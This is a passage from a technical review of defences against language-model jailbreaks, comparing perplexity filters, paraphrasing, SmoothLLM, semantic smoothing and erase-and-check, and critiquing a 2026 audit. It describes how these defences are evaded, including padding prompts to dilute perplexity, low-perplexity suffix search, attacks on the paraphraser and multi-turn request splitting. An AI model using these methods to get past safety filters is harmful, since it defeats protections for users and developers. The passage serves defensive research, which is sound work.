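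The test data also contained 23 prompts that people had written to jailbreak GPT-4, and the classifier missed all of them. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that their method doesn't detect human-written jailbreaks, which have perplexities much like those of ordinary text. A perplexity check in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) also flagged none of the readable jailbreaks it was tested on.

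### Attackers who know about the filter

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested plain and windowed filters on five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters each. Each model scored its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests without suffixes. These requests would therefore always pass on their own, and the filter could respond only to an added suffix. The windowed filter split prompts into ten-token pieces, and its threshold was the highest perplexity of any piece in AdvBench.

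A 500-step search using two of the models, Vicuna and Guanaco, found the suffixes, which were 20 tokens long. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing the refused behaviour. Without a filter, it was 79% for Vicuna and 96% for Guanaco. With either filter, at most 1% of the suffixed prompts got through on any model.

Jain and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. They now searched for suffixes that would both make the model comply and have low perplexity, with a weight setting the balance between the two aims. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, nearly all the suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. These suffixes made the model comply only about as often as a harmful request with no suffix. Higher weights made the attack useless.

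Researchers used to image classifiers were surprised that the search methods of 2023 couldn't find suffixes that were both fluent and effective. Someone attacking an image classifier can usually meet an extra condition like this easily, because they can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, but a text search has to replace whole tokens. Jain and colleagues warned that this might change quickly if somebody invented a better search method.

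Shorter suffixes did better even then. With the same weight, ten-token suffixes had an average success rate of 52%, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter. For 20-token suffixes, the figures were 32% and 17%. Success and passing the filter were counted separately, so at most 32% of the ten-token attempts did both. That is a serious obstacle to an attacker who gets one attempt, but much less of one if the attacker can run the filter privately and keep searching.

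The filters also rejected ordinary prompts. Jain and colleagues ran them on AlpacaEval, a standard set of normal instructions, and the share of prompts that each filter flagged varied a good deal between models:

| Scoring model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
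| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

They summarised this as about one in ten prompts and called perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed". Most of the people it blocked would also be innocent. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a windowed filter that catches every attack and flags 8.9% of other prompts will flag about 90 prompts in 1,000, only one of which is an attack.

### The Purple Problem

When a defence fails, it can be hard to tell whether the developers defined harm badly or enforced a good definition badly. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) avoided this problem with a harmless rule anyone can check, that the model must never write the word "purple".

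Kim and colleagues collected 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make, and trained three chat models to answer without it. On ordinary test questions, the best version of each model avoided the word every time, but optimised suffixes defeated this training almost completely. The researchers then added a perplexity filter of the kind Alon and Kamfonas had proposed. It separated the suffixed prompts from the natural ones perfectly, and the combined defence stopped every suffix attack on all three models.

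The defence largely failed when Kim and colleagues adapted the attack to it. They padded the prompt with predictable prose, which lowered the average perplexity, just as 480 ordinary tokens can hide 20 strange ones. Almost all of the padded prompts had a lower perplexity than any natural question in the test, although they still contained the gibberish. The defence then worked on 0% of the prompts for one model, 6.7% for Vicuna and 24.2% for Llama 2. Also rejecting prompts with suspiciously low perplexity wouldn't help for long, since an attacker can use a little less padding to bring the score into the normal range.

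Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity and length could have stopped their attack. That seems right for scores computed over the whole prompt. But a windowed filter would score the gibberish suffix separately, so padding elsewhere in the prompt wouldn't change that score. The attacker would have to make the suffix itself less surprising, which Jain and colleagues found difficult in 2023.

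The two groups also disagree about what an attacker is likely to know. Kim and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the system, including the model's parameters, and argue that secrecy gives little protection because attacks developed on one model often work on others. Jain and colleagues think that a company can realistically keep its filter secret, as Apple does with parts of Face ID, and that a defence has value if it makes attacks take much more computation. Padding is a problem for both positions, because it takes hardly any computation and anyone who guesses that the filter averages over the prompt can try it.

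### What a low score shows

A text with low perplexity is humanlike only in the sense that it is statistically likely under one scoring model. This is weak evidence that a person could plausibly have written it. Kim and colleagues' prompts, which consisted of bland prose with a string of gibberish attached, scored as more likely than real questions.

A low perplexity score is weak evidence that a demonstrator could have been in the model's situation. A developer could strengthen this evidence somewhat by training the scoring model on the demonstrators' own experience. If the demonstrators are a hundred librarians, for example, the scoring model could learn from the letters they received. A low score would then mean that a new letter resembles those letters, which is closer to what the human bound requires than a resemblance to text on the web.

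But repetition lowers perplexity. In a transcript of several hundred similar exchanges, later exchanges tend to be easier to predict than early ones, so the average perplexity falls as the transcript grows, even as the situation gets further from anything a librarian has met. Scoring the text in windows doesn't solve this, because the later windows have the lowest perplexity if the scoring model takes the earlier text into account.

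Many readable jailbreaks pass perplexity filters because people wrote them. They are humanlike both in who wrote them and in how likely their text is, so a filter that admits them is applying its standard correctly.

### Who gets rejected by mistake

People write plenty of text with high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137 and "This film is bad" about 237, but misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the first sentence's perplexity to about 1,045. The threshold of 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas would reject the misspelled sentence, even though any reader would understand it, and accept the other two. The effect is this large because the sentence is short, but chatbot users send many short messages.

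Alon and Kamfonas saw the same thing in their ordinary prompts. The high scores came mostly from single words and short phrases in conversations, especially those with words from other languages, mathematics, programming code, misspellings or irregular symbols. A few one-word messages that make sense as replies, such as "yes" and "continue", got no score, presumably because the software scores a token only when another comes before it. A developer could score these messages together with the earlier conversation, but that would make the whole-prompt average easier to dilute.

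The evidence on less common languages is indirect. A scoring model trained mostly on English gives low probabilities to text in other languages, so a threshold set on English prompts should reject more prompts in those languages. Many detectors of machine-written text also rely on a language model's probabilities, and *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compared several of them in 18 languages. The established ones largely failed on languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese and Arabic, and on languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish. Detecting machine authorship is a different task from detecting gibberish, but these results suggest that a developer would need to test a filter separately in each language that users speak.

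Specialist writing can also have higher perplexity than deliberately misleading text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied attacks that plant misleading documents for a system to look up and pass to a language model. In a collection of financial texts, the genuine documents had an average perplexity of 20.1 and the planted ones 11.4. A randomly chosen genuine document would score higher than a randomly chosen planted one about 80% of the time. A filter that rejected high-perplexity documents from this collection would therefore remove mostly genuine ones and let planted ones through. In two collections of general-knowledge questions, the scores of genuine and planted documents overlapped heavily.

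### Newer checks

Work since 2025 has refined these filters without changing much about what they can detect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test of one on Google's Gemini models, against instructions that an attacker hides in something the model will process for a user, such as an email. The filter scored only the email, so the rest of the conversation couldn't dilute the average perplexity, and the researchers set the threshold using harmless emails.

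When attackers used a search that produces gibberish, the filter caught 75% of attacks on one version of Gemini with no false alarms, and 68% on another with false alarms on 1% of harmless emails. The filter caught 90%, with about 0.6% false alarms, when the attacker had prepared the text on a smaller open model. It worked best with windows of 20 tokens, catching 81% with no false alarms and about 90% with false alarms of 1% or less. It did poorly against readable attacks, as the researchers expected.

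These false alarm rates are far below the 6% to 9% that Jain and colleagues found. But emails are less varied than AlpacaEval's instructions, and a threshold fitted to harmless emails tends to suit other harmless emails. The Gemini researchers warn that code, web addresses and mathematics would probably cause more false alarms, and that there may be no single threshold or window size that suits every topic.

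Some newer checks don't use the average. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens and takes their neighbours into account, which should help because the gibberish from a search usually comes in one unbroken run. A developer could then cut out the suspicious part instead of rejecting the whole prompt.

*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters per token, which doesn't require a scoring model. The tokenizer usually has a single token for a common word but has to split a scrambled one into many short pieces, so disguised text has fewer characters per token. The same is often true of text in languages that the tokenizer's vocabulary covers badly, so this check could penalise some of the same people as a perplexity threshold.

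Another approach is to train a classifier on examples of gibberish and normal text. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the gibberish scanner from the popular toolkit LLM-Guard as a defence. Unlike a fixed perplexity threshold, a trained classifier can learn that typing errors are harmless, but it can also learn too narrow an idea of normal text. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) ran a gibberish detector on image-generator prompts from a benchmark of requests that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The prompts had an average perplexity of 505, and the detector flagged 51% of them, though they aren't gibberish. People often write image prompts as strings of disconnected phrases, which a detector trained on ordinary sentences may well classify as gibberish.

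The harm a false alarm does depends on how the developer responds to it. Jain and colleagues suggest that a developer could pass a high-perplexity prompt to another defence instead of discarding it, or use repeated alarms to identify malicious users. Someone who misspells a word might then get a slower or slightly different answer rather than a rejection.

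## Paraphrasing, altered copies and an audit of the checks

A developer who distrusts a prompt can paraphrase it instead of rejecting it, and give the model only the paraphrase. If the paraphrase is always ordinary prose, the model never reads gibberish, even when a user types it.

Rewriting takes some control away from the attacker, who chooses the original prompt $x$ but not the version $y$ that reaches the model. If the rewriter produces $y$ with probability $R(y\mid x)$, the inequality $M\varepsilon$ from the discussion of guarantees applies with

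$$M=\max_y\frac{R(y\mid x)}{P(y)}$$

Suppose the rewriter picks at random from a million paraphrases of 50 tokens each, and each has a probability of about $10^{-65}$ among human prompts. Then $M$ is about $10^{59}$, and with an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ the bound on the average error is about $10^{53}$. That is a million times lower than the bound for a perplexity filter with a threshold of 20, but it still rules nothing out, so the case for rewriting has to come from experiments.

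### Paraphrasing by a second model

Jain and colleagues tested this idea alongside their perplexity filters. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, paraphrase each prompt, and gave the paraphrase to one of three open models. They hoped that the paraphraser would keep the sense of an ordinary instruction but fail to copy an optimised suffix exactly. The attack success rates were:

| Model | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased | Bare request, no suffix |
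|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it did nothing about requests that already worked without a suffix. Alpaca complied with 95% of the bare requests, so there were few refusals for paraphrasing to restore. The small drop to 88% with paraphrasing came from ChatGPT sometimes recognising a harmful prompt and refusing to paraphrase it. Some of the protection therefore comes from ChatGPT's refusals and not from the change of wording.

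The defence made the models less useful, lowering their scores on AlpacaEval's normal instructions by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna, given that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that the loss would be greater for prompts that contain examples for the model to learn from.

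They therefore recommend paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged. If paraphrasing lowers quality by 10% and their windowed filter flags 8.9% of ordinary prompts, the average loss on ordinary prompts is about 0.9%. But a readable jailbreak that passes the filter would reach the model unchanged.

An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can attack it too. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and found an input that made it return a chosen ten-token gibberish string exactly. They had access to Llama 2's parameters and expect the attack to be much harder without them. The proposal is still circular, because the paraphraser is itself a language model and must behave as intended on strange input if the protected model is to receive only ordinary input.

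Jain and colleagues also tried a gentler change called retokenization, which keeps the text the same but splits some of its tokens into smaller pieces. At the setting that worked best, the success rate of suffixes on Vicuna fell from 79% to 52%. However, Vicuna also complied with 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%. They suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in their usual form, and that it refuses less reliably when something disturbs that form. This could be a problem for any defence that disturbs the input.

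### Voting over altered copies

Optimised suffixes are brittle. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing a tenth of a suffix's characters at random could cut its success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Their defence, also called SmoothLLM, uses this brittleness in four steps:

1. The program makes several copies of the prompt and changes some characters in each copy at random.
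2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which is another program, labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. The program takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers from the winning side.

Suppose there are seven copies and the attack fails on each one with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. The majority is safe if the attack fails on at least four copies, which happens with probability

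$$\sum_{t=4}^{7}\binom{7}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{7-t}$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, the four terms are about 0.115, 0.275, 0.367 and 0.210, so the majority is safe about 97% of the time, compared with 80% for a single altered copy. With $\alpha=0.1$, the sum is only about 0.003, so voting reduces the chance of a safe result from 10% to 0.3%. Voting favours whichever outcome is already more likely, so it helps only if a single copy is safe more than half the time.

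Robey and colleagues calculate $\alpha$ by assuming that a suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed. In their Llama 2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix on average. If eight changes are enough to break the attack, $\alpha$ is about 0.78, close to the first example. If five are enough, it is about 0.99. If the attack still works after 16 changes, $\alpha$ is zero and adding copies does not help. A readable request with 16 wrong letters is still easy to understand, so there is no reason to expect a small $k$ for readable attacks.

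With more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of suffix attacks to below 1% on both models. Two copies cut it from 98% to about 14% on Vicuna. An adaptive attack did no better than an ordinary one, but Robey and colleagues had to run its search against a simplified version of the defence, because the search needs gradients that the real defence doesn't provide.

They also tested readable jailbreaks written by another language model. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of these attacks by 60%, and a perplexity filter reduced it by 32%. SmoothLLM cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. So some readable attacks do depend on their exact characters, which is unexpected under the simple picture of $k$-instability.

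Answering every altered copy takes extra computation, and the alterations make the answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. At higher rates of alteration, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Robey and colleagues note that several automatic judges count such a reply as a jailbreak because it isn't a refusal.

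SmoothLLM works against the human bound by making inputs less humanlike. People rarely send messages in which one character in ten is random, so an imitator has had little chance to learn how its demonstrators would respond to one. The defence protects the imitator against one kind of strange input by giving it another, though the random changes aren't chosen by someone trying to cause harm.

### Voting over rewrites

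A defence can vote over copies that still look like ordinary prose. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random character changes with seven kinds of rewriting. The model corrects the prompt's spelling, puts its verbs in the past tense, swaps words for synonyms, translates it into French, summarises it, paraphrases it, or reformats it with headings and lists. A small trained network chooses which rewrites to use for each prompt. It mostly chose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction and tense changes for harmless instructions.

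Ji and colleagues generated attacks on undefended models and then tested several defences against them. The table below shows the results for Vicuna. The last column is the share of detailed instructions, such as "answer in lower case", that the model followed on harmless prompts.

| Defence | Suffix attack | Readable attack written by a language model | Readable attack refined by search | Instructions followed |
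|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| One paraphrase by a second model | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing characters | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Vote over chosen rewrites | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

Choosing the rewrites to suit the prompt gave the best balance, blocking most attacks while hardly affecting Vicuna's ability to follow instructions. Llama 2's instruction-following score fell more, from 44.7% to 31.1%. Each attack rate comes from only 50 requests, so small differences between rows mean little.

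The readable attacks did better when Ji and colleagues aimed them at the defended model. Against the best version of the defence, the attack written by a language model succeeded on 34% of requests to Vicuna and the one refined by search on 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without a defence in the same test. The defence more than halved both rates, but an attacker with 50 requests would still expect to get 17 to 21 of them answered.

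### What a rewrite keeps

Voting over summaries worked much better than voting over paraphrases because a summary leaves things out. Ji and colleagues explain that summarising can remove a fictional scenario that an attacker has built around a request. A faithful paraphrase keeps the scenario and therefore preserves the attack.

The same applies to anything in a prompt that misleads through its meaning. Suppose a man writes to a library claiming to be the executor of a dead reader's estate and asking for that reader's borrowing records. If he is lying, a good paraphrase repeats the lie in different words. The rewriter can't drop the claim only when it is false, because it can't tell whether it is. If it drops all such claims, real executors' letters lose the one fact that justified the request. The scores for following instructions reflect this loss, because the summaries that stopped more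 attacks also lost more of what harmless users asked for.

A rewriter must change the effect of an attack without changing the meaning of the prompt, which is possible only if the attack doesn't work through its meaning. That is plausible for a gibberish suffix, although Ji and colleagues have some evidence that even gibberish carries meaning for a model. They had Vicuna paraphrase 100 suffixed prompts. In 17 cases the suffix disappeared, but in the other 83 it became a recognisable instruction, such as to use a certain tone, format or language. They then showed people a model's answer to one suffixed prompt and two paraphrases, one of that prompt and one of the same request with a different suffix. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

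A model asked to paraphrase nonsense may invent a meaning, but an invented meaning wouldn't help people match paraphrases to answers. Vicuna was also interpreting suffixes found by attacking Vicuna itself. If the result is right, paraphrasing sometimes translates a gibberish attack into a readable one instead of removing it. The readable versions seem to be much weaker attacks, since voting over paraphrases cut the suffixes' success rate from 100% to 12%.

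Paraphrasing can make a text humanlike in two of the three senses, by making it statistically likely and something a person could have written. It doesn't affect the third, which is whether a demonstrator could be in the situation the text describes. For example, paraphrasing every line of a transcript of several hundred exchanges doesn't reduce the number of exchanges.

### Erase-and-check

Another approach is to remove the added text. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, assume that an attacker adds a string to the end of a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text as harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then deletes up to $d$ tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each deletion. If the filter flags any version, the method rejects the prompt.

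If the added string has at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The method therefore catches every request that the filter would have caught on its own, whatever the attacker adds. Write $h(P)=1$ if the filter flags the request $P$, and $\mathrm{EC}(P+s)=1$ if erase-and-check rejects the request with a string $s$ added. The theorem says that

$$\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\mathrm{EC}(P+s)\bigr]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[h(P)\bigr]\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens,}$$

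where the averages are over any distribution of harmful requests.

This guarantee holds even when an attacker chooses the input, which a perplexity threshold can't offer. A developer doesn't have to anticipate the attack and can work out the guaranteed rate by running the filter on ordinary harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests. Without the erasing, an added string of 20 tokens could make DistilBERT let every harmful request through.

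The guarantee holds only if the attack consists of a harmful request plus at most $d$ extra tokens, and the filter recognises the request without them. DistilBERT's training set included other AdvBench requests, so the 100% applies to requests much like those it was trained on. The guarantee doesn't cover a prompt that spreads the harmful purpose through a whole story, because deleting the end leaves a shorter story rather than a bare request that the filter is sure to recognise.

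The method needs many more checks if the extra tokens can appear anywhere in the prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens, deleting up to 20 from the end requires 21 checks. Deleting any continuous run of up to 20 tokens requires about 1,800, and deleting any combination of up to six tokens requires about 1.3 billion. Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. When the method deleted tokens only from the end, Kumar and colleagues found that it wrongly rejected no more than about 3% of harmless prompts, but ChatGPT had written those prompts for the test.

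Ji and colleagues got much worse results when they included erase-and-check in their comparison. It held the success rates of all three attacks on Vicuna to 10% or less, and it worked better against the readable attacks than any of their own rewrites. But Vicuna's score for following instructions fell from 46.8% to 22.9%, which they blame on false alarms. The protection against readable attacks came from a strict filter rather than from the theorem.

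### The audit of August 2026

Most of these defences started out as answers to optimised suffixes. Pratap and colleagues set out to test whether the assumptions behind them hold for readable jailbreaks. They collected 100 from more than 40 public sources, including online forums, code repositories and academic papers, and also wrote some of their own. They ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, first without a defence and then with each of five:

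- SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10% of the characters replaced.
- Erase-and-check, deleting up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.
- Semantic smoothing, the vote over rewrites, with seven copies.
- Self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote.
- A perplexity filter with a ten-token window and five different thresholds.

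They tested a sixth defence, a monitor that reads a conversation after each turn, on separate four-turn conversations. The audit has 13,800 records in total but far fewer independent tests, because the records include repeated runs at different settings. For example, the perplexity filter's 3,000 records come from 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds.

Before looking at the data, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the pattern they would expect if readable attacks broke it. They predicted that SmoothLLM's $\alpha$ would be close to zero, meaning that attacks would succeed at least as often as they did without the defence. They also predicted that deleting more of the prompt would make no difference to erase-and-check, that the attack would survive in every copy made by semantic smoothing, and that the filter would detect hardly any attacks. Fixing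 predictions in advance makes it harder to explain away the results, though all of these predictions were that the defences would fail.

These are the attack success rates for single prompts, in percent:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
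| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

With no defence, four of the six models refused every prompt. None of the defences lowered the mean success rate by more than 2.67 points, and SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing raised it. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the success rate was higher than with no defence.

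The predictions were mostly correct. Erase-and-check gave the same mean of 13.16% at all three depths, even when it deleted an average of 198 tokens. The perplexity detector flagged none of its 3,000 records, because the jailbreaks had perplexities at or below those of harmless prompts. It therefore missed all 346 successful jailbreaks in those records.

Voting can raise the compliance rate when some prompts work reliably, as it did for Phi-4. If Phi-4 had complied at random with 24% of the copies of any prompt, a vote over seven copies would have lowered the rate to about 6%, but semantic smoothing raised it to 32%. The successes must have come largely from particular prompts that worked in most of their rewritten copies, which matches the finding that the votes on a prompt tended to go nearly all one way.

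### How much the audit shows

The audit is a preprint, and some of its conclusions are stronger than its data. With 600 answers per condition, a gap of up to about four points could easily be due to chance, and none of the changes in the mean for single prompts is that large. The data therefore support the claim that these defences brought no large improvement on average, but they don't establish that SmoothLLM or semantic smoothing makes models less safe overall.

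The clearest case of harm is the rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues give it a p-value of about 0.03, which means a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the defence had no effect. But they didn't adjust for making 30 comparisons, and one of 30 could easily reach that level by luck. Granite's fall under self-denoised smoothing, from 56% to 28%, is twice as large and has a p-value below 0.001, although they call Phi-4's rise the largest single-turn effect in the study. They suggest that Phi-4's rate rose because random characters disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal. This is still plausible, and Jain and colleagues had seen Vicuna refuse less often after retokenization.

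The perplexity filter's column is odder. A filter can only block a prompt or let it through, so it can't make a model comply with a prompt it would have refused. Yet with the filter in place, Gemma's success rate went from 0% to 5%, and Phi-4's went from 24% to 11% even though the perplexity detector never flagged a prompt. Pratap and colleagues mention that a second rule, based on token ratios, filtered another 803 records, which might explain the fall on Phi-4 but can't explain the rise on Gemma. The most likely explanation is that the models, which choose their words partly at random, answered differently on different runs, or that the judge scored their answers differently.

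Erase-and-check has the same problem, because the published method also only blocks prompts, yet DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 11% under it. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 missed jailbreaks among records where every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe. The published rule rejects a prompt if the filter flags any version, so it should have caught all 91. Their implementation may have differed from the published one, perhaps by judging the model's answers to the shortened prompts.

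Either way, five of the 11 cells in which a defence seemed to make things worse belong to defences that can't make things worse if they work as published. Two of the other six are rises of 1.5 and 4 points on DeepSeek-R1, smaller than the unexplained 11 points. A better design would run each model several times without a defence to measure how much its results vary. *SoK* (2025), a test bench with 20 attacks and nine defences, at least compares every defended run with the matching undefended run.

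Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, labelled the answers. Three people checked a sample of its labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. Automatic classifiers make mistakes, and a few mislabelled answers could produce rates of 1% to 5% on models that otherwise refuse everything. The larger figures for Phi-4 and Granite are less sensitive to such errors.

Nobody adapted the prompts to the defences, so a determined attacker should do at least as well, and a defence's failure against these prompts is strong evidence that it is weak. The prompts were also public, so the developers of the 2026 models may have trained against some of them, which could be why four models refused everything. The defences could not improve on those refusals, so nearly all the evidence on whether the defences help comes from 200 undefended answers by Phi-4 and Granite, 80 of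 which were jailbreaks.

### Where other tests disagree

Ji and colleagues reported large reductions in the success of readable attacks, while the audit found almost none. The difference is probably due in part to the attacks used. Ji and colleagues used readable prompts that a program had tuned against one undefended model, and a prompt that works partly because of its exact wording may stop working when the wording changes. The audit used publicly shared prompts, which tend to be those that keep working as people edit them for new models. Newer work on smoothing still relies on automated attacks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), for example, tests its defence against three of them.

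In *SafeAligner*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrasing and a perplexity filter against five kinds of attack: two designed by hand, one that hid the request in a cipher, one that used other languages, and one refined by a search program. GPT-4 rated the safety of the answers from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). Paraphrasing raised the average score from 1.83 to 3.05 for Qwen1.5 and from 3.15 to 4.32 for Phi-3, while the perplexity filter lowered both models' scores slightly. Both defences slightly raised the score of Llama 3, which was already 4.37 without them.

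Paraphrasing helped most when the input didn't look like ordinary English. Against the cipher, the score rose from 1.44 to 3.70 on Qwen1.5 and from 1.44 to 3.60 on Phi-3. Against the two hand-designed attacks, it rose by no more than half a point on either model, even where it could have risen much further. Against the one that places the request inside a fictional scene, it rose from 1.74 to 2.22 on Qwen1.5 and from 3.48 to 3.62 on Phi-3. These results fit the audit better than the average scores suggest, since the audit's prompts were mostly hand-designed.

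Both earlier comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, which, when undefended, complied with far more attacks than most of the audit's models did. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for single prompts, the choice of model matters much more than the choice of defence. Their table supports this, since the gap between Granite and the four resistant models is larger than any change a defence produced.

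The four-turn conversations weaken even that advice. Attackers split a request into several messages, each polite and harmless on its own, and the models complied in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations even with the monitor running. OLMo 3.1 complied 5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 75.7%, although DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 of the single prompts. The audit has no version of this test without the monitor, so it can't show whether the monitor prevented any jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak, and in 15% of those that didn't. Pratap and colleagues had to choose the rule for raising an alarm because the published method doesn't specify one, and another rule might have done better.

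## Readable text found by automated search

The August 2026 audit used readable jailbreaks that people had written or collected. A program can also search for readable prompts, with a naturalness check as one more condition each candidate has to meet.

How much a fluency requirement slows the search depends on how the search generates candidates. Swapping single tokens rarely produces fluent text, and when Jain and colleagues added fluency to the search objective in 2023, the attack lost most of its effectiveness. A search in which a language model writes each candidate produces fluent text from the start, because language models mostly write text that language models assign high probability. Suppose one draft in 50 makes the target comply and a perplexity filter lets 90% of drafts through. If a draft's chance of passing the filter is unrelated to whether it makes the target comply, the attacker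 needs about 56 drafts on average instead of 50.

Two kinds of automated search for readable text date from 2023. In evolutionary rewriting, a program varies and combines prompts and keeps those that come closest to working. In the other, one language model repeatedly revises a prompt in response to another model's replies. Ji and colleagues tested an attack of each kind against their defence, a vote over rewrites. Both attacks succeeded on at least a third of requests to Vicuna once the search took the defence into account.

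Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared 37 jailbreak methods on the same 313 requests, scoring each reply from 0 (useless to the attacker) to 1. The best single method averaged 0.74 on both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.72 on Llama 3.1 70B. Only two methods averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective methods used one language model to write prompts for another, either by repeated revision or by persuasion. Two kinds of optimised suffix, the attacks that a perplexity filter catches best, still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but failed on the two newer models even without a filter. The newer models' developers may have trained them against such suffixes.

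An attacker who tried all 37 methods on each request and kept the best reply would have averaged at least 0.95 on every model. That figure is probably a little too high, because the best of 37 noisy scores is often one that the judge overrated. Even so, it suggests that a model's resistance to any one method is weak evidence that it would resist someone who tries many. The 2026 audit has the same limitation, because nobody searched for new prompts against its models.

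### How researchers judge success

Many early jailbreak papers reported success rates near 100%, partly because they counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. One reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test, they found the replies generally vacuous or incoherent.

Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has a language model check whether the reply refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings run from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and

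$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A reply that doesn't refuse but gets 2 out of 5 on both ratings scores 0.25. A program that only looks for refusal phrases would count it as a complete success.

To compare judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies from four models and took the median rating as correct. The second column below shows how far each judge overstated success, on the scale from 0 to 1. The third shows how well each judge's ranking of jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the reverse order.

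| Judge | Average overstatement | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked if the reply refused | 0.35 | −0.29 |
| Language model rating how harmful the reply was | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rating by rubric | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The judges that looked only for refusals tended to rank the methods in the wrong order. StrongREJECT evaluated its own judge, but HarmBench's classifier, which another group built, did almost as well.

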